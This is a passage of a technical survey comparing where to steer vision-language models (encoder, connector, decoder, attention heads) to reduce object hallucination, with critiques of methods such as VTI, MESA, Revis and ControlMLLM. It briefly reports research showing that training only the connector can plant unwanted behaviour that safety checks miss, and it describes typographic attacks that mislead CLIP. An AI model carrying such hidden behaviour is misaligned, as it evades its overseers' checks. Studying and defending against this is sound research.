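The two edits are hard to compare, mainly because their vectors differ in content as well as in location. If the decoder edit had worked clearly better, that might have been because captions are a better source of vectors. A cleaner test would use the same contrast at both sites. In LLaVA, that contrast can't be between true and false captions, because the encoder never receives the caption, but it could be between masked and unmasked pictures, because masking a picture also changes the decoder's states.

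Liu and colleagues also didn't equalise the size of their edits, whereas *The Evidence Anchoring Boundary* did so across decoder layers. They matched caption length instead, which is sensible for a fair CHAIR score but doesn't make the two edits equally strong.

The combined edit has a further advantage because it adds encoder steering to a full-strength decoder edit. CHAIR-S improved when Liu and colleagues increased the strength of either edit from zero. A stronger decoder edit alone might therefore have matched the combination, but the table doesn't include that condition.

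VTI also doesn't show how the effect of steering depends on depth, because it edits every layer of both components. At least one of those edits can't have any effect, since LLaVA doesn't use the output of encoder layer 24.

Results on a second benchmark, MMHAL-Bench, suggest that the edits may suit different types of question. GPT-4 graded the answers from 0 to 6. The encoder edit scored higher on questions about attributes and comparisons, and the decoder edit scored higher on questions about counting and absent objects. Each type has only 12 questions, so a couple of answers could change which edit scores higher.

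### How much comes from shorter captions

*Mitigating Entangled Steering in Large Vision-Language Models for Hallucination Reduction* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, April 2026) retested VTI on 1,000 images. In LLaVA-1.5, VTI lowered CHAIR-S from 48.8 to 40.7, but average caption length also fell from 98.7 to 80.3. Captions became steadily shorter as steering strength increased.

To find out why, they measured how close the model is to stopping at each step. The margin is the score of the best ordinary token minus the score of the token that ends the text:

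margin = max(logit of any other token) − logit of the end token

The margin is the best word's score minus the end token's score, so scores of 12 and 9 give a margin of 3. A model that always picks the top token stops when the margin drops below zero. Zhang and colleagues fed the original and steered models the same text, and the steered model had the smaller margin at every step. VTI therefore makes stopping more likely even when the words so far are identical.

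We can estimate how much this alone would lower CHAIR-S. Suppose that the model invents objects at a constant rate r per unit of text. The chance that a caption of length L contains none is then e^(−rL), so

expected CHAIR-S = 1 − (1 − S)^(L'/L)

where S is the original CHAIR-S as a fraction, L the original average length and L' the new one. Real captions vary in length and may contain more inventions near the end, so the results below are only a rough guide.

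| Study | Model and edit | Change in length | CHAIR-S before | Expected from length alone | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, encoder only | −9% | 51.0 | 47.9 | 43.2 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, decoder only | −10% | 51.0 | 47.5 | 41.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, both | −8% | 51.0 | 48.0 | 35.8 |
| Liu and colleagues | InstructBLIP, encoder only | −10% | 54.0 | 50.4 | 49.1 |
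| Liu and colleagues | InstructBLIP, decoder only | −14% | 54.0 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Liu and colleagues | InstructBLIP, both | −8% | 54.0 | 51.0 | 43.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, VTI | −19% | 48.8 | 42.0 | 40.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen-VL, VTI | −15% | 38.7 | 34.1 | 31.4 |

In the 2026 test on LLaVA-1.5, shorter captions could account for nearly all of the improvement. In the original test on the same model, however, length explains only 3 of the 15.2 points that the combined edit gained. For the single edits in InstructBLIP, the CHAIR-S scores are about what shorter captions would produce. But the CHAIR-I scores also fell, which shortening alone wouldn't cause if the model invented objects at a constant rate, so the edits probably did more than shorten the captions.

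Zhang and colleagues attribute the early stopping to random masking, which they say changes more about the model's state than its tendency to invent objects. This explanation only partly fits VTI. They describe VTI's vector as the state for the original picture minus the state for the disturbed one, but its encoder vector has the opposite sign, and its decoder vector involves no masking. They also report results only for VTI as a whole, so the early stopping could come from either vector.

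The luggage captions suggest another explanation. The decoder vector is the state at the end of the true caption minus the state at the end of the false one. If true captions are usually longer, as in that pair, the difference may partly encode how much text the model has written. Adding it would put the model in a state typical of a long text, so the model would stop writing sooner.

### A vector from the image side, applied in the decoder

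Zhang and colleagues propose a replacement, MESA, which gets its contrast from the image but edits only the decoder. They first record how the model's next-token probabilities change when they blur, mask, shuffle or remove the image. They then train a small network to disturb the image tokens in a way that reproduces those changes. A second objective keeps most of the original probabilities intact but excludes the most likely tokens, because invented content tends to appear among them. Finally, they subtract the disturbed decoder states from the original ones, keep the main direction of the difference at each layer, and add it to the states of generated tokens.

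In LLaVA-1.5, MESA lowered CHAIR-S from 48.8 to 31.0 while making captions only 5% shorter, which alone would be expected to lower the score to about 47. Recall fell from 77.7 to 75.8, much the same as with VTI. On AMBER, a benchmark that also measures how much of the picture a caption covers, VTI lowered the share of invented objects from 10.6% to 6.7%, and MESA lowered it to 6.4%. But VTI also lowered coverage from 50.9% to 47.6%, while MESA lowered it only to 50.4%.

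The result shows that a contrast made from damaged images can work in the decoder, so an image-based vector doesn't have to go into the encoder. It is less clear that MESA isolates hallucination. When Zhang and colleagues trained the small network only to imitate damaged pictures, the objective meant to capture hallucination, CHAIR-S fell to 46.4. It fell further, to 41.6, when they trained the network only to preserve the original probabilities, the objective meant to leave other behavior unchanged.

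### One decoder layer in place of all of them

*REVIS* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a second drawback of VTI, which lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on MM-Vet from 70.2 to 56.4. MM-Vet asks open questions that combine skills such as recognition, reading and arithmetic. The recognition score fell by 17 points and the text generation score by 21, while the maths score rose slightly.

Wu and colleagues trace such damage to vectors that mix visual information with the decoder's habit of guessing. Their method, Revis, tries to separate the two. They run the model on captions with and without the picture and record the state at the end of the text. One vector captures what the picture adds to a true caption:

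v_raw = mean(h with picture, true caption − h without picture, true caption)

The other captures guessing, as the difference between inventing a scene and admitting that there is no image:

v_prior = mean(h without picture, false caption − h without picture, refusal)

They then project the second vector out of the first:

v_vis = v_raw − [(v_raw · v_prior) / |v_prior|²] v_prior

For example, if v_raw is (3, 1) and v_prior is (1, 1), their dot product is 4 and the squared length of v_prior is 2, so we subtract 4/2 × (1, 1) from v_raw and get (1, −1). The result is at right angles to the guessing direction, so adding it doesn't move the state along that direction.

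Steering with the uncorrected v_raw worked well at low strength but got worse above 0.5. At about 0.7, CHAIR scores dropped to zero because the model produced empty or endlessly repeated text, which mentions no objects. Near-zero CHAIR scores should therefore be checked against the captions.

Revis adds the corrected vector at a single decoder layer, and only when the current state points too far away from it. Wu and colleagues set the threshold for "too far" from the model's correct answers to yes-or-no questions about 100 images. To choose the layer, they search backwards from the last layer and take the first one where the states for wrong answers point further from the vector than the states for right answers. A gap of any size is enough, so the rule favours late layers. It selected layer 27 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and the second-to-last layer in the two LLaVA models.

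| Model | Edit | CHAIR-S | CHAIR-I | MM-Vet | MME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | None | 31 | 8.1 | 70.2 | 2,328 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VTI | 35 | 7.5 | 56.4 | 2,084 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Revis | 25 | 8.2 | 72.2 | 2,345 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | None | 54 | 15.8 | 35.9 | 1,754 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | VTI | 35 | 15.6 | 32.9 | 1,507 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Revis | 30 | 14.2 | 33.5 | 1,787 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | None | 30 | 7.5 | 47.0 | 1,804 |
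| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | VTI | 29 | 6.1 | 43.4 | 1,685 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | Revis | 26 | 6.3 | 47.5 | 1,817 |

VTI helped LLaVA-1.5 greatly but did little for the two newer models. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it lowered CHAIR-S from 14 to 9 when captions were limited to 64 tokens, but raised it from 31 to 35 when the limit was 512. Revis avoided most of the damage to other abilities, though not in LLaVA-1.5, where its MM-Vet score was barely better than VTI's.

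The CHAIR figures come from 100 images, so a difference of one point is one caption. When Wu and colleagues raised the strength of Revis in Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 1.0 to 2.0, CHAIR-S was 27, 26, 29, 25, 30 and 29. The headline score of 25 is the lowest of the six and may be partly luck, since the scores at the neighbouring strengths were 29 and 30. The drop from 54 to 30 in LLaVA-1.5 is far too large to be explained by luck.

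Removing the guessing direction isn't enough to prevent collapse. When Wu and colleagues applied the corrected vector to LLaVA-1.5 at every step without the threshold, the model repeated the word "until" in a loop. At a higher strength, its whole description of a girl playing tennis was "image.jpg)". Much of the effect that Wu and colleagues credit to the corrected vector therefore comes from the threshold.

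The comparison of layers is also narrow, covering only the last five candidate layers. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layer 27 was clearly the best. In LLaVA-NeXT, edits at layers 27, 28, 29 and 31 left the POPE averages unchanged, so the threshold probably blocked every edit. These results can't show that those layers are bad places to steer.

Still, Revis reached lower CHAIR-S than VTI in all three models while editing one decoder layer and not the encoder. So gains of this size don't require editing the encoder, although the comparison doesn't show whether adding an encoder edit to Revis would help.

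### When two edits interfere

Edits that work alone can fail together. In March 2026, Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, reported such a failure inside one decoder layer of Qwen3-VL-8B. He trained a sparse autoencoder on layer 21 and picked two sets of features, one that responds to a particular type of visual puzzle and one that separates reasoning questions from plain captioning. The edit rescales the chosen features at the image tokens:

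h' = h + Σ (s − 1) z_j f_j

Here z_j is the activation of feature j, f_j is its direction and s is the scale. Scaling the first set by s = 2 raised accuracy on held-out puzzles by 0.37 points. Editing both sets together, with a change of the same overall size, lowered it by 1.71 points. On NLVR2, a test with pairs of natural photographs, the first edit raised accuracy by 2.54 points and the second lowered it by 6.29.

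Zhou attributes the loss to interference between the sets. But he edited the combined set at s = 0.5, which halves the features, whereas s = 2 doubles them. The comparison therefore changes the direction of the edit as well as the number of features. If the features are useful, halving them should hurt with or without interference. Setting the first set to zero changed 57% of the model's answers, so the features in that set clearly matter. Testing the claim would require editing the combined set at s = 1.5, which changes the features by the same amount as s = 0.5 but amplifies them.

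The geometry gives little support for a collapse either. The average directions of the two sets have a cosine similarity of −0.33, so they partly cancel. If both vectors have length 1, their sum has length √(2 − 0.66), or about 1.16. That is shorter than the 1.41 for vectors at right angles, but still longer than either vector alone.

Layer 10 looked far more fragile in the same study, but accuracy there fell by 16 points even at a scale of 1.0, where the formula gives no change. Something other than the scaling must have caused the drop, most likely the autoencoder's imperfect reconstruction of the activation. The paper describes training the autoencoder only on layer 21, which would make its reconstructions at layer 10 especially poor.

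*DACO*, by Luo, Yang and colleagues, provides a plainer example of overloading. One baseline in its safety experiments adds or subtracts 20 concept vectors at once in the decoder, each at a strength of 0.7. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, this lowered a fluency score from 0.92 to 0.69 and accuracy on MMMU, a set of multiple-choice questions with pictures, from 54.6% to 44.1%. The paper's own method also edits many features, but it removes unwanted ones only as far as they are active, and it kept fluency at 0.91 and MMMU accuracy at 52.1%. The baseline's lower scores may therefore come more from the total size of its edits than from their number.

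Both of these studies combine edits within the decoder. VTI combines an encoder edit with a decoder edit, and their effects were roughly additive.

### Edits inside the encoder alone

Researchers can also edit single concepts inside the encoder by training a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's activations and turning the features that respond to those concepts up or down. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that such edits change what LLaVA writes, even with the connector and decoder unchanged. This doesn't show that the edits make LLaVA more accurate, since they can make it mention a concept that isn't in the picture.

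Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, used the same kind of edit to correct CLIP's errors. Suppressing misleading features improved its results on three tests. One, Waterbirds, pairs birds with misleading backgrounds, so a classifier may recognise the water instead of the bird. Another uses typographic attacks, in which written words in the picture mislead the model, such as a label reading "iPod" stuck on an apple. Joseph and colleagues report the best defence against such attacks at the time. Suppression worked best in CLIP's middle layers, a difference VTI could not have shown because it edits every layer.

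These tests measure how well CLIP itself classifies images, and a better CLIP score need not improve a vision-language model. For example, *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) raises a 24-layer CLIP's classification accuracy on three datasets by steering the class token, a single vector that summarises the whole picture, only at the last layer. This edit would have no effect on LLaVA's answers, because LLaVA takes the 576 patch vectors from the layer before that and leaves out the class token.

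An edit in the middle layers has a better chance of changing the patch vectors that LLaVA receives, because every patch can still take in information from the others in later layers. Removing the word "iPod" there could therefore affect LLaVA's input. Joseph and colleagues' result makes this plausible, but a test of the full model would have to confirm it.

### Editing an encoder that already holds the information

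The probing results on recoloured objects show that the blue of the banana has already reached the decoder when the model answers "yellow". This is a good reason not to try adding more blue in the encoder, but other encoder edits might still help.

VTI provides the clearest counterexample. Its encoder vectors are the same for every picture, so they can't add information about any particular one. Adding a fixed vector to a layer's output doesn't destroy information there either, since subtracting the vector would restore the original. Yet the encoder edit alone lowered CHAIR-S in LLaVA-1.5 by 7.8 points, of which shorter captions would explain only about 3. Recall also rose from 75.2 to 78.6, so the model wasn't just naming fewer objects. The edit must have changed how later layers process information that was already there.

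Editing the encoder can help even when it already represents the right information, because the edit can remove misleading information. In the picture of the labelled apple, CLIP may represent both the fruit and the word, and a probe could find both. Suppressing the word in the encoder helps because it removes the misleading signal before it reaches the decoder.

The drawback is that LLaVA's encoder processes the picture without the question. If an edit erases the label, the model may correctly call the fruit an apple, but it will also have trouble answering when the user asks what the label says. A decoder edit can in principle depend on the question, since the decoder receives both the picture's features and the question.

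## Changing the connector and the image tokens it produces

In a LLaVA-style model, the connector outputs the sequence of image tokens that enters the decoder's first layer. An edit there can influence every decoder layer, but it reaches the text tokens only through attention. If the user sends no image, the edit does nothing, so it can't damage the model's text-only abilities. Qwen3-VL is more complicated because it has several connectors, as Theodoridis and colleagues note.

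Adding one vector to every image token as it leaves the connector is the same as adding that vector to the bias of the connector's last layer. Changing the 4,096 numbers in that bias could therefore make this run-time edit permanent in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

### Shifts the encoder can't produce

Let x be the encoder's vector for one patch and C the connector. If an encoder edit shifts x by a small amount d, the image token becomes

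C(x + d) ≈ C(x) + J·d

The connector's Jacobian, J, is a matrix that gives the change in each output number per unit change in each input number. In LLaVA-1.5-7B it has 4,096 rows and 1,024 columns. An encoder edit d shifts the connector's output at a token by approximately J·d, which is a combination of those columns. These shifts span at most 1,024 of the 4,096 dimensions, so some edits at the connector's output have no encoder equivalent, at least to first order.

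Suppose a connector maps (a, b) to (a, b, a + b). It is linear, so the formula is exact. An encoder shift of (0.1, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.2, 0.3) after the connector, and the third number of any such shift is the sum of the first two. An edit after the connector can add (0, 0, 1), which no encoder shift can produce. The closest possible result is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3), from an encoder shift of (1/3, 1/3).

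On average, a quarter of the squared length of a random direction in LLaVA's 4,096-dimensional space would lie in the subspace the encoder can reach. Steering vectors aren't random, and one computed from differences between pictures may lie mostly in that subspace.

LLaVA's connector is also nonlinear, so J differs from patch to patch. Adding one vector to all 576 patches in the encoder produces 576 different shifts in the connector's output, so "the same vector at both sites" isn't a well-defined comparison.

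The extra freedom is risky because it can give the decoder image tokens that no picture would produce. The connector can only produce vectors on a surface of at most 1,024 dimensions, and a shift outside the encoder's reach generally moves the token off that surface.

This argument depends on the type of connector. Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Embeddings*, give the sizes for three models:

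| Model | Connector | Numbers entering the connector | Numbers leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | Two-layer MLP | 576 × 1,024 = 589,824 | 576 × 4,096 = 2,359,296 |
| Idefics2 | Attention module that condenses the patches | 576 × 1,152 = 663,552 | 64 × 4,096 = 262,144 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | MLP that merges groups of four patches | 576 × 1,280 = 737,280 | 144 × 3,584 = 516,096 |

The connectors in Idefics2 and Qwen2.5-VL take in more numbers than they output, so counting dimensions no longer rules out an encoder edit with the same effect as a given connector edit. But these connectors must discard some small changes to the encoder's output, and an encoder edit can fail for that reason alone.

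### How much the connector loses

If the connector loses visual information, a fixed edit after it can't bring that information back. Li and colleagues looked for such losses in two ways. They first took each image's k nearest neighbours among the encoder's outputs, did the same after the connector, and measured the overlap:

overlap = (neighbours on both lists) / k

If two of three neighbours stay the same, the overlap is 67%. The overlap was about 50% in LLaVA and Idefics2, with a high of 61.6% for LLaVA at k = 100. In Qwen2.5-VL, nearly 90% of the neighbours changed.

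But a point's nearest neighbour can change without any information being lost. For example, (0, 0) is closer to (1, 0) than to (0, 2), but if we triple every first coordinate, (1, 0) moves to (3, 0) and (0, 2) becomes closer. Dividing the first coordinates by three recovers the original points exactly.

A retrieval test on photographs of 200 bird species shows why this matters. The figure is the percentage of searches with the right species in the top five results.

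| Model | Before the connector | After the connector |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 21.82 | 17.22 |
| Idefics2 | 30.81 | 25.28 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 11.74 | 26.44 |

The model with the most disrupted neighbourhoods more than doubled its score. LLaVA's score fell by 21% in relative terms, although the paper's text gives the drop as 41.4%.

For the second test, Li and colleagues trained networks to reconstruct the encoder's output from the image tokens. On COCO photographs, the average error was 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. They normalised the features before training, so if these errors are averages per feature, a network that always predicted the mean would score about 1. If so, LLaVA's connector preserves most of the encoder's output, while the reconstruction network for Qwen2.5-VL learned nothing useful.

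The type of reconstruction network also affects the error. Li and colleagues tried several networks on LLaVA, and on one dataset a small MLP had an error of 0.050, while a larger transformer had an error of 0.237. They used the small MLP for LLaVA's main result but transformers for the other two models, which makes the three models' errors hard to compare. They acknowledge that they can't tell whether information was lost in the connector or the reconstruction network failed to recover it.

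Comparisons within one model avoid some of this. LLaVA's captions scored 86.96 on CIDEr, a measure of similarity to human captions, for the quarter of COCO images that were easiest to reconstruct, and 73.98 for the hardest quarter. Across individual images, however, the correlation between reconstruction error and caption quality was only −0.077. On questions from blind and low-vision users, LLaVA was less accurate when the patches containing the answer had high reconstruction error. In one example, it read an "8" in a picture as "18", and patches showing that number had some of the highest errors. But a cluttered or blurry picture may be harder both to reconstruct and to describe, whatever the connector does.

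These results give little reason to think the connector destroys much information, at least in LLaVA. Editing its output could still make the remaining information easier for the decoder to use.

### Moving attention by editing the image tokens

The clearest run-time edit at this site is ControlMLLM, which lets a user mark part of a picture and ask about it. Wu, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *ControlMLLM*, add an adjustable vector to each image token as it leaves the connector. All the vectors start at zero. The method then measures how much of the prompt's attention to the image falls inside the marked region, averaged over the decoder's layers, and computes

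E = (1 − attention inside the region / attention to the whole image)²

If a fifth of the attention falls on a marked hat, E is 0.64. Raising the share to half lowers E to 0.25. The method runs gradient descent on the added vectors, usually for five steps, and keeps every weight in the model frozen. It does this only once, before the model generates the first word of the answer.

Wu and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B on questions with two options, such as whether the marked object is a cat or a dog. A second set asked which of two pieces of text the region contained. These are the accuracies with box-shaped regions:

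| Change | Objects | Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.72% | 53.57% |
| Colour highlight on the picture | 55.10% | 56.34% |
| Direct edit of the decoder's attention | 36.24% | 26.09% |
| Optimised edit of the connector's output | 60.59% | 61.22% |
| Blur outside the region | 73.39% | 83.60% |

The comparison is unfair to the decoder edit, which looks far worse than the connector edit. Guessing would give about 50%, so the decoder edit's score of 26% suggests that it often stopped the model from giving a usable answer. Wu and colleagues applied the decoder edit at one strength for all questions, even though they point out that the right strength varies from example to example. The connector edit adapted to each example and had safeguards against changing too much.

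Blurring the rest of the picture worked much better than either. On objects, the connector edit gained about a third as much. Wu and colleagues include blurring as a rough upper limit on what LLaVA can recognise, but it is also a simple alternative for anyone who can alter the picture.

With more optimisation steps, the region's influence on the output kept rising but accuracy fell, so the method has to stop early.

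The edit also worked with the Q-Former in InstructBLIP, where accuracy rose from 49.81% to 54.91% on objects and from 26.46% to 28.94% on text. *Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, keeps the adjustable image tokens and adds a more stable optimiser and a correction for bias from the prompt.

ControlMLLM can take the question into account, which fixed encoder edits can't. Like the encoder, the connector never receives the question, but the gradient passes back through the decoder, which does receive it. Extending the gradient through the connector to the encoder's output would be a good way to test whether the extra dimensions after the connector matter, but Wu and colleagues optimised only the image tokens.

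*Interpreting and Editing Vision-Language Representations to Mitigate Hallucinations* (2024) also edits image representations at run time. In InstructBLIP, the edits reduced the number of invented objects from 4,545 to 2,672. The number of correctly detected objects barely changed, from 14,178 to 14,189, so the reduction didn't come from the model simply saying less.

### Blaming the connector and editing elsewhere

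Several methods trace a fault to the connector but correct it elsewhere. *ETA* (2024) attributes safety failures mainly to the continuous vectors that represent the image, but adjusts the model's response. In *Two Birds, One Projection*, Han, Seol and colleagues (2026) blame poor coupling between the encoder and the language model, but edit the last input token at the final decoder layer. (The "projection" in their title refers to removing a direction, not to the connector.) Shi and colleagues build the reference point for their steering vector from connector outputs, but add the vector at a later decoder layer.

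In principle, an edit at a later layer can cancel the effect of an earlier fault. But the success of an edit at the final layer is not evidence that an edit at the connector would work. We know of no safety correction applied at the connector at run time.

### MoReS and the missing baseline

Training is a different kind of intervention because it can fit thousands or millions of numbers to a large dataset. MoReS, from Bi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA Steering*, is close to steering in form. It freezes the decoder and learns a small linear change to image tokens at every decoder layer, so it covers far more than the connector's output. The change is

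h' = h + W_up(L(h) − W_down·h)

In MoReS, W_down extracts a few coordinates from the image token h, L computes new values for them, and W_up adds the difference between the new and old values to h. For example, if W_down extracts only the first coordinate of h = (3, 4) and L computes a new value of 5, the result is (5, 4). In the 7B model, the smallest version has 0.262 million trainable parameters, or two vectors of 4,096 numbers at each of 32 layers. By default, MoReS changes 1% of the image tokens, or about 6 of 576.

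Bi and colleagues trained a 3B model on LLaVA's instruction data. They compared MoReS with other ways of tuning the decoder, including LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices, and IA3, which learns to rescale certain activations.

| Method | Trained parameters in the decoder | GQA (visual reasoning) | POPE | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 2.78 billion | 61.6 | 87.2 | 61.5 |
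| LoRA | 188.7 million | 59.7 | 87.9 | 59.9 |
| IA3 | 0.49 million | 52.1 | 86.9 | 57.1 |
| MoReS, smallest | 0.164 million | 52.1 | 87.6 | 56.9 |
| MoReS, largest | 0.655 million | 51.8 | 88.2 | 57.4 |

Bi and colleagues say MoReS performs comparably to LoRA with hundreds of times fewer parameters. That is fair for POPE, but MoReS is about 8 points behind on GQA. When they tuned the 7B model for single tasks, MoReS trailed LoRA by 13.5 points on one set of questions about diagrams (64.2 against 77.7).

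The evidence on hallucination is mixed. On a harder benchmark, MoReS scored 42.6, compared with 39.3 for IA3 and 37.4 for full fine-tuning. Its lead on POPE is small and uncertain because the paper reports inconsistent scores. The hallucination table gives LoRA 86.7 and a method called Adapter 87.9, but the main table swaps the two scores.

The main comparison also lacks a model with the same connector training and an unchanged decoder, so we can't tell how much MoReS itself contributed. The results hardly depended on which layers it changed. Editing only the first, middle or last half of the decoder gave averages between 56.9 and 57.7, against 57.3 for all layers. Bi and colleagues recommend the deep layers if one has to choose, but such similar averages could equally mean that the edit does little at any depth.

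Changing more tokens affected accuracy, often for the worse. Raising the share of edited image tokens from 1% to 100% lowered accuracy on the diagram questions from 84.0% to 67.7% in the 3B model. On VizWiz, a set of photographs taken by blind people, accuracy rose from 59.2% to 60.5%.

### Training the connector

The connector's weights can have a large effect on behaviour. *ProjLens* (2026) reports that training only these weights is enough to install unwanted behaviour, so a safety check that covers only the encoder and the decoder would miss it. *E²AT* (2025) reports that training the connector to withstand adversarial images improved robustness more than training the encoder the same way. This comes closest to a direct comparison of the two components, but it involves retraining and leaves out the decoder.

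Other work changes several things at once, so its results don't isolate the effect of editing the connector. *Safety Alignment for Vision Language Models* (2024) adds a separate safety connector, 64 trained safety tokens, and classifiers that can trigger a rewrite of the prompt. *Test-Time Warmup for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) retrains the connector and language model together on each test image, then discards the new weights. *AIGCs Confuse AI Too* (2024) compares two architectures and finds that AI-generated images increased hallucination less in a model without a Q-Former than in one with it.

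### A fair test of all three sites

We know of no controlled test that compares run-time edits at the connector with edits at both the encoder and the decoder. Such a test could compute a vector v at the connector's output from masked and unmasked pictures, the contrast that would also suit a fairer test of VTI. For each image token, we can split v into two parts:

v = J·d + r

Here d is the encoder shift that comes closest to producing v, and r is the remainder that no encoder shift can produce. In the tiny connector above, v = (0, 0, 1) gives d = (1/3, 1/3) and r = (−1/3, −1/3, 1/3).

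Adding d in the encoder and J·d after the connector should have nearly the same effect. If they don't, the edit is too large for the approximation to hold. Adding r alone would then show whether the extra dimensions after the connector are useful or disruptive.

For the decoder, the test would apply a vector from the same contrast at several depths, first to the image tokens and then to the text tokens. Every edit should be the same size relative to the activations it changes. Edit strengths should be chosen on separate pictures, with random vectors of matching size as a control.

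## Changing single attention heads and neurons

A decoder edit usually changes a layer's whole output at the chosen positions, but that output is a sum of smaller parts. The decoder in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each layer, and each head has its own attention pattern. If only a few heads carry image information to the answer, editing just those heads might improve grounding and do less damage elsewhere.

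### What a head adds to the residual stream

At a given position, head j outputs

o_j = Σ_p α_j(p) · O_j V_j h(p)

Here h(p) is the residual stream at position p as it enters the layer, and α_j(p) is the share of the head's attention that goes to p. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the matrix V_j reduces h(p) to 128 numbers and O_j expands them back to 4,096. The attention sublayer's output is the sum of the outputs of its 32 heads.

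The first way to change a head is to scale its output:

o' = s·o

Setting s to zero removes the head. *VIB-Probe* (2026) scales heads only at steps where a trained detector signals a high risk of hallucination. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses mean ablation, a gentler way to remove a head, which replaces the head's output with its own average over all token positions.

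The second way adds a vector:

o' = o + a·v

Because the sublayer sums its heads' outputs, adding a vector to one head's output is the same as adding it to the whole sublayer's output. If the vector is added before the head's output projection O_j, the possible shifts span at most 128 of the 4,096 dimensions. Adding a vector to a head therefore can't do anything that adding one to the whole layer can't, although studying heads may be a good way to find the vector.

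The third way changes where the head attends. A head computes a score S(p) for every position and turns the scores into shares with a softmax, so we can add a bias b(p) to the scores of the image tokens:

S'(p) = S(p) + b(p)

If b is the same for every image token and the image's share of attention was m, the new share is

m' = m·e^b / (m·e^b + 1 − m)

With b = 1, a share of 20% becomes 40%. Like scaling, this edit has an effect that depends on the current picture, so no fixed vector can reproduce it. The same three edits work for heads linked to refusal, style or reading text.

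### How researchers choose heads

Choosing heads that attend strongly to the image, or to the right part of it, takes the least compute. But a head can attend to the right object and contribute little, because its output also depends on V_j and O_j. A head can also matter without attending to the image, for instance by moving a colour from the question tokens to the last token.

A second method trains a probe on head outputs and picks the heads it finds most useful. *VIB-Probe* ranks heads by

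I = |g · o|

where g is the gradient of the detector's risk score with respect to the head's output. If g is (0.2, −0.1) and o is (3, 4), I is 0.2. This approximates how fast the risk score changes as we scale the head, but it measures influence on the detector. Scaling such a head could lower the risk score and leave the next word unchanged.

The third method removes a head and measures how the answer changes. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination* studies prompts that state the wrong number of objects. It ranks heads by how often removing each one restores the true count, then removes the top 1, 3, 5 or 10 together. This tests the effect on behaviour directly. However, testing heads one at a time can miss some that matter, because if two heads carry the same information, removing either alone may not change the answer.

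In *Targeting the Attention Heads Behind Object Hallucination in LLaVA*, Sandhu, Senapati and Kammachi (2026) combined two of these methods. They shortlisted heads whose attention to the image drops around mentions of invented objects, then removed candidates and measured the change in the probability of the invented word. This left 32 heads in LLaVA-1.5-7B.

The methods' results partly agree. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in LVLMs via Attention Imbalance Rectification* (2026) compares twenty heads that strongly affect hallucination with twenty that don't, and finds that the first group attends more to text. It suggests that these heads still behave as they did in the text-only model LLaVA was built on.

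### Heads that carry colour to the answer

Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal LLMs*, looked for the heads that let LLaVA answer questions such as "What is the color of the dog?" They used 1,000 photographs of animals and scored each head by how much its output raises the log probability of the correct colour b:

score = log p(b | h + o_j) − log p(b | h)

Both probabilities come from applying the logit lens at the last position. If adding the head's output raises the probability of "brown" from 0.10 to 0.20, the score is log 2, or about 0.69.

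Head 6 in layer 19 stood out, accounting for 19.4% of the total importance when LLaVA answered from a picture, compared with 6.2% when it answered from a sentence such as "Dog is brown." Otherwise, LLaVA used much the same heads for both kinds of question, with eight of the top ten in common. LLaVA and Vicuna, its text-only base model, also shared eight of their top ten heads on the text questions. Visual training seems to have reused heads that could already look up a colour.

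The important heads match the animal in the question with image patches showing that animal, then copy the colour from those patches. When Yu and Ananiadou asked about a different animal, attention to the 20 most important patches fell from 0.807 to 0.564. Averaging attention over all heads would have hidden this pattern. In one example about a dog's colour, average attention was higher on a pillow than on the dog.

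They ranked heads without changing any, so the study has no random-head control and no side effects to measure. The score covers only a head's direct contribution to the answer. It would miss an early head that matters because later layers use its output, and it doesn't show that the model needs head 6. When Zhang, Yadav and colleagues blocked the direct path from the image to the last token in LLaVA-1.5-13B, little changed, so other routes may be able to replace such heads.

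### Three heads that point at an object

A different criterion finds different heads. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, searched for heads that show where an object is. They gave each model 1,000 pictures with a description of one object, and kept heads whose attention to the image, measured from the last text token, was above a threshold (24% in LLaVA-1.5-7B). They then looked for compact attention maps, using spatial entropy:

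H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

To compute the entropy, they mark every patch with above-average attention and group neighbouring marked patches into blobs. P(C) is the share of marked patches in blob C. A single blob gives an entropy of zero, and two blobs of six and two patches give 0.56. For each picture, they list the ten heads with the lowest entropy. The heads listed most often across pictures are the localisation heads.

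In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the top two heads for locating a described object are heads 24 and 13 in layer 14, five layers before the head that stood out for colour. Adding up the attention maps of three heads gave a correct box around the object in 86.5% of cases on one standard test, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a model trained to output boxes. Using more heads didn't help in a related test on object outlines, where LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 74.2 with three heads, 74.1 with four and 65.4 with five.

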